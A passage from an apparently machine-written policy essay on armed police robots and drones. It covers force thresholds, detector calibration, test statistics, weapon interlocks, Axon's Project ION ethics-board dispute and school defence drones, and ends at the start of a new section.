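An officer standing five metres from a man who seems to be raising a gun may be killed if he waits. D, the harm from waiting, is therefore high, and the officer's threshold for using force may be close to 0.5. If an operator several streets away sends a robot instead, and nobody else is near, the man can destroy only the robot, so D is small and the threshold is closer to 0.98. If force were used at exactly these thresholds, one in two of the people the officer targeted would be harmless, compared with one in 50 for the robot.

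A remote operator in a safe room also can't plead fear for his own safety, an excuse that people readily grant the officer. Alexander (2018), in *The Need to Attend to Probabilities*, asks how confident someone defending other people must be to avoid blame. He chose defence of others because such a defender isn't acting out of fear for himself, which might excuse a mistake. The law may also have to take account of the remote operator's lack of such fear.

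Operators who have time to wait may not use it well. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, reports the argument that a robot could let police face a suspect from a safe distance and use an irritant where they would otherwise have used a gun. It also reports the opposite concern, that police may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. The same operator could do either on different days, and the threshold is only a standard for judging what he does.

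Police1 warns that legally requiring officers to exhaust every alternative in a fast-moving incident could endanger them and others. This is a claim about D. It is persuasive when potential victims are within the attacker's reach, but weak when the suspect is alone in a building that police have surrounded.

A hostage is a reason to use force on weaker evidence, even if every officer is safe, but a smaller reason if the robot's weapon is inaccurate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of deferral varies from case to case. Here that cost, the harm from waiting, should also depend on whether the threat is real. Suppose the harm is 4 if the man is about to shoot the hostage, but only 0.2 if he is harmless. With F = M = 10, force then has a lower expected harm than waiting when p is above about 0.71, compared with 0.98 when the man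 was alone. If the weapon might also hit the hostage, adding an expected harm of 2, the threshold rises to about 0.86.

D also has to include the harm from mistakes by whoever receives the referral. In Oviedo, the software mistook a clarinet for a rifle, and human reviewers confirmed the alarm. If reviewers got one referral in 20 wrong, and each mistake caused a harm of 10, they would add 0.5 to D. A D of 0.2 would become 0.7, and the threshold for acting without them would fall from 0.98 to 0.93. Taken literally, the formula lets the machine act with less certainty when reviewers are careless. Improving the review is plainly a better response, but a formula with a fixed D leaves it out.

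### Why a confidence score is not p

The score printed next to a box on the operator's screen usually covers less than p does. A score of 0.95 for "gun" is about the object in the man's hand, whereas p also depends on whether he is about to use it. If half the people holding guns at such calls are about to shoot, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 gives a p of less than 0.48. How common guns are at the scene also matters, as the base-rate calculation showed.

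The detector's confidence score may be wrong even about what the object is. A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten readings given 90% confidence are correct. Many detectors are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their scores imply.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. Suppose an operator uses force whenever the score exceeds 0.98, but only 90% of the people with such scores are real threats. The expected harm of force is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, five times the 0.2 expected from waiting.

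A detector can be well calibrated and still be useless. If one person in ten at a certain kind of call is armed, software that gives everyone a 10% chance of being armed is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish armed people from unarmed ones. A department buying a detector therefore needs to ask about both its calibration and its rates of misses and false alarms.

Deliberate deception is harder to deal with than poor calibration. Calibration describes how often a score was right in past cases, and a score based on ordinary footage doesn't include the probability that someone has staged a different kind of case to fool the system. A robber may carry a convincing replica gun. A hostage-taker could make a hostage stand at the window holding an unloaded gun. Hoax callers already send armed police to the homes of people they dislike, and a drone operator who expects a gunman will interpret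 the picture accordingly. Researchers have printed patterns that hide the person holding them from a person detector. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article about machines that can use force, predicts that armed robots with some autonomy will be vulnerable to hacking, in which case the operator may not be looking at the real scene.

### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a detector's predictions into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

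ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of predictions in group k and n is the total.

Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 85 right, then makes another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages them, is 5 points. That average is misleading for a decision about force because all the error is in the high-confidence predictions, which are the ones someone would act on. ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, although an overconfident gun detector is more likely to get a harmless person shot.

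Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result can also depend on how researchers draw the groups, especially in small tests. They therefore report the Brier score as well, which needs no groups because it is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes.

The most common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled pictures. A constant above one makes the model less confident. The most likely label stays the same, so the model makes as many mistakes as before.

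### What happens to calibration in unfamiliar conditions

Most of the recent measurements come from models that label whole photographs, and none come from police drones used to look for guns. They are still relevant to police use because they show how calibration changes when a model is used in different conditions from those in which engineers tuned it.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models with three newer ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The newer ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the pictures correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 9.4 points. The older Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly, with an ECE of 3.8 points. The newer models' calibration error was mostly underconfidence, which is safer in a weapon than overconfidence. Temperature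 scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1.

They then tested the models on ImageNet-V2, a new set of real photographs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points, while that of the newer ones fell by 2.2 to 3.7. The improvement was partly luck, because unfamiliar pictures tend to make a model overconfident and the newer models had started out underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. Correcting the calibration beforehand can remove this benefit. When Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling on EVA, another newer model, and then tested it on the most heavily corrupted pictures, its ECE was 3.4 points higher than without the scaling.

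Other tests were less encouraging. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose steadily as the images became more corrupted under every method tested, and the standard repairs did especially badly on noisy pictures, like those from a camera at night. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model had an ECE of 40 points, and temperature scaling left it at 40.3 because the engineers had chosen the constant using only clear pictures. A different output layer, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence with similar accuracy.

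*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55 points in the most extreme example, where models trained on photographs had to label sketches. The paper's own method often reduced them to below 15. Night footage from a drone is probably closer to an ordinary photograph than a sketch is, so the errors would probably be smaller than 55 points. But even a 15-point error would be far too large for a threshold of 0.98, which leaves only two points for error.

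Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, training 420 models on eight tasks that ranged from wildlife photographs to mammograms. The most effective way to improve a single model's calibration under changed conditions was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. Averaging several models also helped. But better calibration under changed conditions often came with worse calibration in normal ones. A police department could face a similar choice between tuning a system for ordinary daytime calls or for rare, difficult ones at night, and it would have to know which calls are likely to involve force.

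Detectors, which must find objects as well as label them, have further calibration problems. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that in new surroundings a detector's calibration can vary with an object's type, size and position in the image, so a single correction that suits a nearby car may be wrong for a distant hand. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports calibration errors of 8.5 and 8.7 points on two sets of street scenes for a detector intended to cope with unfamiliar images.

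A well-calibrated detector can still miss things, which for an armed robot could include a bystander behind the target. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a test in which recalibration made a street-scene detector's confidence scores more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air. In another test, a detector whose designers had set its cut-offs on one collection of street scenes erred mostly by missing objects when tested on a second collection. The review concludes that setting cut-offs once, on familiar data, doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate on other data.

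### How much a clean test record proves

A manufacturer may skip the argument about scores and report that its system made no errors in testing. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n independent tests without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) takes logarithms to get n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so with 95% confidence the error rate is below about 3/n.

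To claim an error rate of one in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The documentation for `reliability`, a statistics package for engineers, gives the exact number as 2,995 and adds that a single failure invalidates the claim. After one failure, the manufacturer would need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

Doctors have used this rule since 1983, when the Canadian statistician Hanley published it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. People could make the same mistake about police robots. Suppose American police had used robots against people six times since Dallas and never chosen the wrong person. The 3/n shortcut is too crude for such a small number, but the exact calculation gives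 an upper limit of about 39%, so this record would be compatible with a method that picks the wrong person more than one time in three.

The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Three thousand frames from one video are closer to one trial than to 3,000, and results from tests on mannequins may not hold for a frightened crowd. Updated software may make different mistakes, so the previous version's clean record doesn't automatically apply to it.

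To justify a threshold of 0.98, the tester must count only the cases in which the system would have used force and show that fewer than 2% of them were wrong. About 150 such cases without an error would be enough, but a department whose system reached the threshold once a month would need more than 12 years to collect them.

Departments could collect this evidence without arming anything. They could run the software on footage from unarmed drones, record when it would have recommended force, and compare the recommendation with what officers found. Large drone programmes fly enough missions to begin this work. But officers often never learn what happened, which was also a problem with Chicago's gunshot alerts. Leaving out the unclear cases would probably make the system look better than it is.

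### The objection to weighing harms

Many philosophers and lawyers would reject this approach even if every probability were exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard view that killing and injuring people is wrong because they have strong moral rights against it. Someone who attacks others may lose those rights, which philosophers call becoming liable to defensive harm. A harmless person who happens to look dangerous has done nothing to lose them, yet the formula weighs his death against other harms.

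This matters when M is large. If a gunman might kill five hostages, M could be 50 instead of 10, and the basic threshold would fall to 10/60, or about 0.17. The police could then kill a man who was probably harmless, because the disaster he might cause would be so great. Some philosophers accept that a small chance of a terrible attack can justify lethal defence, but a harmless man could fairly object to being killed because of a danger he had nothing to do with.

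Evidence about groups raises a related problem. Suppose six of the ten people in a room are attackers and nothing distinguishes them from the other four. For each person, p is 0.6, above the basic threshold of 0.5, so the formula would allow force against any of the ten. Yet the only evidence about any particular person is that he is in the room. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, an article on automating police force, objects to treating people as sums of features and probabilities, and doubts that even the best prediction justifies an irreversible action.

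In most legal and moral traditions, defensive force must also be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would do. The basic formula compares force only with doing nothing, so it would justify force against a man who is certainly dangerous even if the police could stop him by locking a door. Deferral adds one alternative but leaves out others, such as negotiating, evacuating the building or using a shield. At Dallas, p was close to one. Critics can reasonably ask whether the police had to kill the suspect when they did, but a more accurate estimate of p would not have helped answer that question.

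The formula also doesn't count the harm done to a real attacker. If a man is certainly going to shoot at a robot and nobody else is nearby, M is roughly the price of the robot. The threshold will be very high, but certainty exceeds it, so the formula would permit killing him to save a machine. *Policing Police Robots* notes that the law values life over property and infers that, if robots are merely property, they shouldn't be allowed to defend themselves. Including the harm to the attacker, A, changes the threshold to F/(F + M − A), and no probability is high enough when A equals or exceeds M. But deciding how much an attacker's life counts, especially if he is mentally ill or acting under threat, requires settling the question about liability that the formula was supposed to avoid.

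The best reply is to use the formula only to rule force out. The police would have to show that force is necessary, proportionate and aimed at someone who has made himself liable to it, and also that p is above the threshold. Someone who cares only about total harm should refuse to use force below the threshold. So should someone who cares about rights, since force on such weak evidence is even harder to reconcile with rights. The philosopher Lazar connects the two ways of thinking by arguing that a killing is a worse wrong the more likely it is that the victim was not liable to be killed, which would make probability matter to rights themselves.

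Any minimum below 100% accepts the deaths of some innocent people, but so does every rule that allows force, because, as Alexander observes, no defender can know for certain the facts that would make his action permissible. An officer who acts on a "reasonable belief" is also acting on some level of probability, though nobody has written it down. Philosophers haven't settled how to judge such cases. According to the John Adams Institute, Jennifer Page tested five accounts of defensive killing under uncertainty on a hypothetical police shooting and found three of them plausible.

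For the reply to work, the minimum would have to stay fixed however many lives are at stake, because if it fell as M grew without limit, it would eventually rule out very little. Suppose a department sets it at 90%, and an operator is 85% sure that a man is about to kill five hostages. If M is 50 and F is 10, the expected harm is 42.5 from holding back and 1.5 from using force, yet the minimum would forbid force. Supporters of a fixed minimum have to accept this result or make an exception for hostages, which would bring back some of the weighing they wanted to exclude.

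Operators could also come to treat a published minimum as permission to use force. An operator who sees a score of 0.98, and knows that this is the department's minimum, may feel that he is expected to fire. He would be less likely to make that mistake if he had to record, before seeing the score, why nothing short of force would work.

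## Limiting what the weapon can do

A force threshold restrains a robot only if the robot's operator respects it. Designers can reduce this dependence on the operator by limiting what the weapon can physically do. Under MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, designers should first try to remove a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add devices that guard against it, and then add warnings. Procedures and training come last because they fail whenever somebody forgets or ignores them.

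### No weapon, no lethal weapon, or a weaker one

The most reliable safeguard is to build the robot without a weapon mount, a firing circuit or any command that could trigger a weapon. The robot then can't shoot anybody, although its operator may still mistake a lighter for a pistol and armed officers may act on that mistake.

Officers can get around this check by improvising, as they did in Dallas with the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. Such robots are hard to make harmless. Many carry a disruptor, a tool that fires a jet of water into a suspected bomb, so they already have a firing circuit. Keeping weapons off patrol robots and drones is easier because a department can buy models with no arm and no spare power socket for a payload.

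A ban on lethal payloads is weaker because the mount stays on the robot. It also requires agreement on what counts as lethal, which is difficult for a small explosive charge meant only to open a door. A connector that accepts only one kind of Taser cartridge would enforce the ban better than a written rule. EFF wants the ban to cover both drones and ground robots, and to include pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions.

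The next option is to allow a weapon but cap how much harm it can do. A standard Taser shock lasts five seconds. In guidelines published with the US Justice Department in 2011, the Police Executive Research Forum warned that more than 15 seconds in total may increase the risk of death or serious injury. An officer with a handheld Taser has to keep count during a struggle, whereas a robot could count automatically and cut the current at 15 seconds. But two robots counting separately could shock the same person for a total of 30 seconds. A time limit also doesn't prevent injuries from falls, such as down a flight of stairs.

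The equivalent for a robot that rams people is a speed limit. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy. A one-kilogram drone has about 360 joules at 60 miles per hour, roughly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour, and about 90 joules at 30 miles per hour.

### Arming and firing as separate steps

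An interlock prevents a weapon from firing until specified conditions are met. The most important interlock on an electronic weapon separates arming, which connects the weapon to its energy source, from firing, which releases that energy. If a single command did both, a slipped finger or a software fault could cause an accidental shooting.

Military engineers have long dealt with this problem in fuzes, the devices that set off shells and warheads. The US standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical condition. At least one of those conditions must arise only once the launch has begun, such as the acceleration of a shell in a gun barrel. A shell dropped in a warehouse should therefore stay safe. The standard also requires the calculated chance of a safety failure before the arming sequence begins to be no more than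 one in a million.

The designer of an armed police robot could follow the reasoning behind a fuze standard, although nobody has to apply one to a Taser. An officer would close a physical switch on the robot before sending it out. Once the robot was in range, a supervisor would confirm that force was permitted, which would release a lock for a few seconds. The operator would then fire with a control that had no other function. After one shot the weapon would return to its safe state, and the supervisor would have to confirm again before the operator could fire another.

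Several interlocks protect people much better than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two interlocks each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in shared software, both fail together about once in 20,000 uses, which is 50 times as often.

Interlocks can also block justified force. If a weapon has five of them and each wrongly blocks 2% of justified shots, together they will block about 10% of those shots. A department that expects to use the weapon against people who are about to kill should ask the manufacturer for this combined rate as well as the misfire rate.

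### When the power, link or camera fails

A weapon should become safe when something fails. Designers can do this with a switch that needs continuous power to stay closed. If the battery dies or a wire breaks, a spring opens the switch and disconnects the weapon.

The radio link needs a similar safeguard. The controller can send a short signal several times a second, and the weapon can disarm itself if the signals stop. It should stay disarmed when they resume. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, has a comparable rule that resetting the stop must not by itself restart the machine.

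A delay in the control link is more dangerous than a lost link, because the operator may not notice it. During a two-second delay, a man running at five metres per second covers ten metres, and someone else may move into the line of fire. A command to fire should therefore expire within a fraction of a second. Frozen video is a similar hazard, because a still picture of a man in a doorway looks much like live video of a man standing still. The weapon should lock if the latest picture is too old.

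A drone and its weapon have different safe states. Cutting all power would disable the weapon but also make the drone fall, endangering anyone underneath, so the system has to disconnect the weapon while the drone keeps flying or lands. Engineers can make this easier by giving the weapon a small controller separate from the flight computer.

Disarming the robot can still lead to deaths if the threat is real. For example, an attacker who blocked the radio signal would disable the weapon. At a siege that officers had already surrounded, they could take over with their own weapons, but people in a school still waiting for the police would be in more danger.

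### Who is at the controls

None of these devices helps much if the wrong person can operate them. Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, though it can't stop an authorized officer from shooting the wrong person. In June 2022, when Axon announced plans for Taser drones, it promised a system that would admit only approved and trained operators and record everything they did. Such a record helps investigators, provided that officers don't share passwords and nobody can edit it.

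An intruder might try to take over a robot, block its link to the operator, give it a false position or show the operator a false picture. The intruder might also steal a legitimate user's login, or attack the software supplier rather than the police department. Encryption protects messages on their way to the robot, but it doesn't stop someone who has logged in as an approved operator. A physical arming switch helps because an intruder can't close it remotely.

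Security matters more as fleets grow, because a breach of a control room could affect every robot connected to it, whereas a stolen handheld Taser can hurt only the people near the thief. Designers can limit the damage by letting the control room disarm weapons remotely but requiring someone on the spot to arm them.

### The safeguards for Project ION

Project ION is the most fully documented attempt to combine such checks. Axon told its AI Ethics Board, an outside advisory panel of 12, about the proposed Taser module in 2021, and the board studied it for more than a year. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's deliberations. Nine of the report's authors had resigned from the board, so it is partly their account of a dispute they took part in.

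Several board members considered armed drones unacceptable for controlling protests or patrolling the border. The board limited its study to a small trial in which police would use ION where they might otherwise use guns. The Taser of the time had a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually had to be closer than that to hit their target reliably. Officers often couldn't safely get close enough to an armed person, but a drone could.

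The board ruled out lethal weapons and autonomous firing. A human would have to decide on every shot, and an operator could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun. The board also wanted controls against misfires and targeting errors, protection against hacking, and "high accuracy rates across different weather conditions".

However, it declined to set exact benchmarks for accuracy. That was understandable for a product still in development, but without them a manufacturer could describe many different results as high accuracy. Exact benchmarks would also have shown how much testing was needed. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that fewer than one shot in 100 goes astray requires about 300 trials without an error, and a separate claim for rain or strong wind would require another 300.

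The most distinctive safeguard was the firing lock-out, which would prevent the officer from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with policy. If a department allowed ION only against armed suspects, for instance, the supervisor would have to confirm that the suspect was armed. The lock-out is useful for restraining an angry or hasty operator, but less so when the supervisor is watching the same misleading video as the operator. In Oviedo, the reviewers who approved the clarinet alert had the same image as the software.

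The board's line-of-sight rule could have provided the missing independent evidence. It would have required officers operating ION to be at the scene and able to see both the drone and the suspect directly before firing, so they could notice a bystander outside the camera's view. But the board made an exception where a direct view would endanger officers, and the trial was meant for situations where being near the suspect was dangerous. Unless officers could watch from a safe distance, the exception might have applied in many of the cases the board wrote the rule for.

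Any software that helped aim the Taser would have to pass a public, independent audit for racial and other bias. Drones would record every incident in full, even when nobody fired, and Axon would publish the footage with appropriate redactions. Axon would also collect data on how accurately the system identified and targeted suspects. Outsiders could have used those records to calculate the error rates that the board left unspecified, but only after people had been shot.

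Axon would be able to disable or take back a department's equipment if the department misused it. One way was to sell ION as a service, so that the company could block a customer. A supplier with this power can act faster than a court, but it would lose income by doing so. The board left the details for later.

### Whether Tasers replace guns

The case for ION depended on officers using a Taser drone instead of a gun, but they might use it in situations where they would otherwise have talked. At the board's request, Axon paid for a social scientist to review research on handheld Tasers. Friedman and colleagues report that only three of the studies could support any conclusions about cause and effect.

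| Place | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Police force before and after officers received Tasers | Use of force rose by 10% overall, with no fall in the use of firearms | Force fell after new training in 2012, so the effect depended on more than the weapon |
| Las Vegas | Officers with and without Tasers in training scenarios | Tasers replaced intermediate and higher levels of force | The officers were in no real danger |
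| United Kingdom | Shifts with and without Taser-equipped officers | Officers used some type of force 23% more often on Taser shifts | Researchers did not choose at random which officers carried Tasers |

Officers in Chicago used Tasers in place of lower levels of force, or no force at all. This result is the most worrying for Axon because it comes from real police work and the extra force did not reduce shootings. But the improvement after retraining suggests that a department can influence how its officers use the weapon.

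The Las Vegas result is what Axon would hope for, but officers who know the suspect is an actor may make calmer decisions than they would on the street. In Britain, more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Taser training first, which would make the weapon's effect look larger than it is. Most British officers also carry no gun, so Tasers can replace few shootings there. In the most recent year for which the board had data, police killed 11 people in Germany and three in England and Wales, compared with more than 1,000 shot dead in the United States.

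None of the three studies involved a drone. Remote control could make officers slower or quicker to use force, so it isn't clear whether the results for handheld weapons overstate or understate the problem.

Using Tasers more often matters because they sometimes cause serious harm. Most people suffer minor injuries or none, but some break bones or injure their heads when they fall. The barbed probes can cause burns and puncture wounds, and can blind someone if they hit an eye. A drone firing from above might hit the face or head more often than an officer aiming at the torso, which the figures for handheld Tasers would not reflect.

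Amnesty International, which Friedman and colleagues cite, counted at least 500 deaths in the United States after police Taser shocks between 2001 and 2012. In one large group of such deaths, about 90% of the people were unarmed. Reuters had identified 1,005 deaths by 2017, and coroners or medical examiners had listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them. In many of the other cases, the person had also taken drugs, had a heart condition or struggled with officers, so the total overstates the number of deaths that the shock alone caused. These figures predate the newest Tasers.

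### Why the board still voted no

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial. Members voted on the assumption that Axon would implement every safeguard, so the majority rejected the best version of the proposal the board could design.

The four members in the minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify trying ION in a few cities. Police were shooting and killing more than 1,000 people a year, and nothing else seemed to be reducing the number. According to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, the members with police experience described people who might have survived if officers had carried such a device. Some of the minority also relied on the requirement that elected representatives approve ION before any department used it.

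Axon later calculated from The Washington Post's records of fatal police shootings that officers could likely have used a less-lethal drone in 57% of them, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. It estimated that a better handheld Taser with a longer range might prevent about 40%, and the two together up to 72%. The drone would therefore add up to about 32 percentage points to what the handheld weapon could achieve. Axon did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it. Even in shootings where police could have sent a drone, it might not have arrived in time or worked.

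The majority accepted that ION might save lives, but they doubted that police departments would follow the rules. Departments already had Taser policies, yet officers had used Tasers on young children and people in handcuffs. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and when a claim succeeds, the officer's employer usually pays. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Even if Axon vetted them carefully, it would not know which officers they might hire. One study found that, in an average year, nearly 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by another agency.

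Better interlocks would answer only part of this objection, because even if a lock-out requires a supervisor's approval, the supervisor may still give it. Some of the majority also worried that a successful trial would encourage competitors to sell armed drones with fewer safeguards. The board also discussed whether the opposite might happen if Axon set a high standard and customers came to expect it.

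### The school announcement and the resignations

On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had killed 21 children and teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the previous month. Axon acknowledged that most of the board had advised against its earlier plan, but said the recent shootings were a reason to reconsider.

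The new plan was much broader than the trial the board had rejected. Drones would sit in school ceilings in cases resembling smoke detectors, and a trained pilot would fly one remotely after a teacher pressed a panic button, according to Fortune (2022). Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, suggested that each drone might carry up to four Taser darts. Axon wanted to incapacitate a gunman in under 60 seconds and have a complete system ready in 2024.

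The board had never evaluated the use of Taser drones in schools. Many members thought it impractical, because Tasers often fail against body armour and a drone can't get through a closed door. Axon suggested cutting openings in the doors. The plan also relied on live video from cameras throughout the school, and the board had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had pleaded with Axon to hold back and that it had broken its commitment to consult them. One of them, the Chicago community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the original trial, but she told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and questioned whether every school in the country would need a drone.

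Smith announced a pause on 5 June but never promised to abandon the idea. According to Barrett (2022), he said the announcement had been intended to start a conversation and regretted that some board members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

### Axon's plan in 2026

Axon has since considerably expanded its work on police drones, but it does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale. In 2023 the company called armed robots an "early concept" and told The Markup that it had no such product to sell. It also bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of indoor drones and ground robots. By 2025 Axon was selling Sky-Hero machines to police with optional strobes or distraction lights, according to DRONELIFE (2025).

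Axon was still discussing the school plan in October 2025. TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), a summary of an interview, describes drones that would wait on school roofs, fly themselves to an attacker and use targeting software. A police department would decide whether to fire, but the software would already have chosen the route and might have influenced whom the operator was looking at. This proposal gives the software more to do than the 2022 version, in which a human pilot would fly the drone.

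Smith's letter to shareholders in Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not mention armed drones. He credits handheld Tasers and virtual-reality training with some early progress towards Axon's goal of halving gun deaths between police and the public by 2033. Deaths had fallen by nearly 10% from their peak, though he concedes that it is too early to say Axon's products were the cause. If handheld Tasers prevent many shootings, fewer will remain for a drone to prevent.

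In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, a leading maker of police drones, which would raise its stake to about 37%, according to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026). Axon will also become the only company selling Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. Axon already makes Tasers and will now control much of the supply of drones that could carry them, though neither report mentions putting Tasers on Skydio drones.

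Some members of Congress have proposed a bill to create a federal trial of police drones with non-lethal devices, for emergencies such as shootings and hostage-takings (Office of Senator Jim Justice, 2026). Members of the House had introduced a similar bill, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*, in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025).

### Campus Guardian Angel

While Axon was still discussing the idea, Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up from Austin, Texas, began installing less-lethal drones in schools. The drones are about the size of a pizza and are kept in armoured boxes inside the building. According to Roebuck (2026) in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, they carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper projectiles or gel, and can ram an attacker at up to 60 miles per hour.

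Deltona High School in Florida was the first to install the drones. It has 13 boxes with three drones each, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. They cover selected places such as the cafeteria, gym and auditorium, not the whole school. ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reports that at least nine American schools were getting the system in July 2026. By August the plans included schools in Colorado as well as Florida and Georgia, according to Martin's *3 states are testing out drones* (2026). Several schools were still not using the drones in October. Florida has nevertheless authorised three more districts to join, according to WSVN's *Drone program expands to new Florida districts* (2026).

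The operators work for the company, not the police, and sit in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from Deltona. When someone at a school presses a panic button, competitive drone racers fly the aircraft. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, another team member tracks the attacker, one selects views from the school's cameras, and others talk to teachers and arriving police. A tactical commander, usually with hostage rescue experience, is also in the room.

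According to Roebuck, the company asks the police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. Since any school shooting is an emergency, asking permission is a much weaker check than ION's firing lock-out. The operators also lack the direct view that ION's board wanted. They would have to tell the attacker from an armed defender using cameras alone, and Deltona has both a sheriff's deputy and guardians on campus. The company assigns somebody to locate the deputy, which should help if he answers in time.

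### The case for school drones and the doubts about them

The company bases its case for the drones on speed. It says that a school shooting typically lasts about 120 seconds, and it aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Justin Marston, one of its founders, compares the drones to a sprinkler system. He argues that a school with sprinklers still needs fire drills and extinguishers, but he would not send his children to a school without sprinklers. Another founder, Bill King, told Tampa Bay 28 that making a gunman do anything other than shoot people would be a success.

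Even on these figures, much of the attack would happen before the drones stopped the gunman. If somebody pressed the button 30 seconds after the first shot, the drones would reach him at 45 seconds and incapacitate him at 90. They could still save lives by distracting him in between. Trevor Autrey, the deputy at Deltona, also expects the drones to help him find the attacker sooner and to distract the attacker during a confrontation.

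These times are the company's targets, and no drone has yet faced a real school shooter. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the drones flew around a mannequin. The pilots also practise by racing through real and simulated buildings. This shows the pilots can fly quickly indoors, but a real shooter, unlike a mannequin, may run, shoot back or hide among frightened pupils.

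Closed doors are a more basic problem. The drones can't open them, and teachers lock doors during a shooting to protect their pupils. The drones may be able to reach a gunman in the corridor while pupils stay behind those doors, but they may not reach one who is behind a closed classroom door, as the Uvalde gunman was. The drones carry lances that can break ordinary windows but not those with ballistic film, which some schools install for security.

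Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that attackers move quickly and that several teachers may press their buttons at once, making the gunman hard to locate. He also objects that the cost may lead schools to neglect lockdown practice and staff training that are more likely to save lives. Leasing the drones and the response team costs about 50 cents per square foot a year, or about $100,000 for a 200,000-square-foot school. State grants are paying for the first schools, so they don't have to choose between the drones and other spending.

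False alarms could be a larger problem than any of these. Blad reports that 13 shootings at American schools in 2026, as of 21 May, had injured or killed someone other than the shooter. Suppose there are 30 such shootings a year among roughly 100,000 public schools, and each school has one false panic alert every ten years. There would then be 10,000 false alerts a year, or more than 300 for every real shooting.

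If the harm of wrongful force, F, is 2 and the harm of a missed attack, M, is 50, the basic threshold for using force, F/(F + M), is about 4%. Only 0.3% of alerts in this example are real. The operators should therefore launch the drones to look, but should not use force until they see or hear something that makes a shooting much more likely. If they see a man firing at pupils, they have no reason to wait before using force.

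The school trials are unlikely to show whether the drones can stop an attack. At the assumed rate of 30 shootings a year, nine average schools would together experience one about every 370 years. The trials could show how often the drones launch by mistake, how often operators lose the video link, and whether anyone gets hurt during a false alarm. Before adding more schools, the states paying for the trials could require the company to publish those figures.

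## Limiting what the machine may decide

Interlocks can stop a weapon from firing by accident or without approval. They don't protect a harmless person if software marks him as a threat and the operator, relying on the software, approves the shot. A department that buys a robot with any autonomy therefore also has to decide which choices to leave to the software.

### From remote control to a goal

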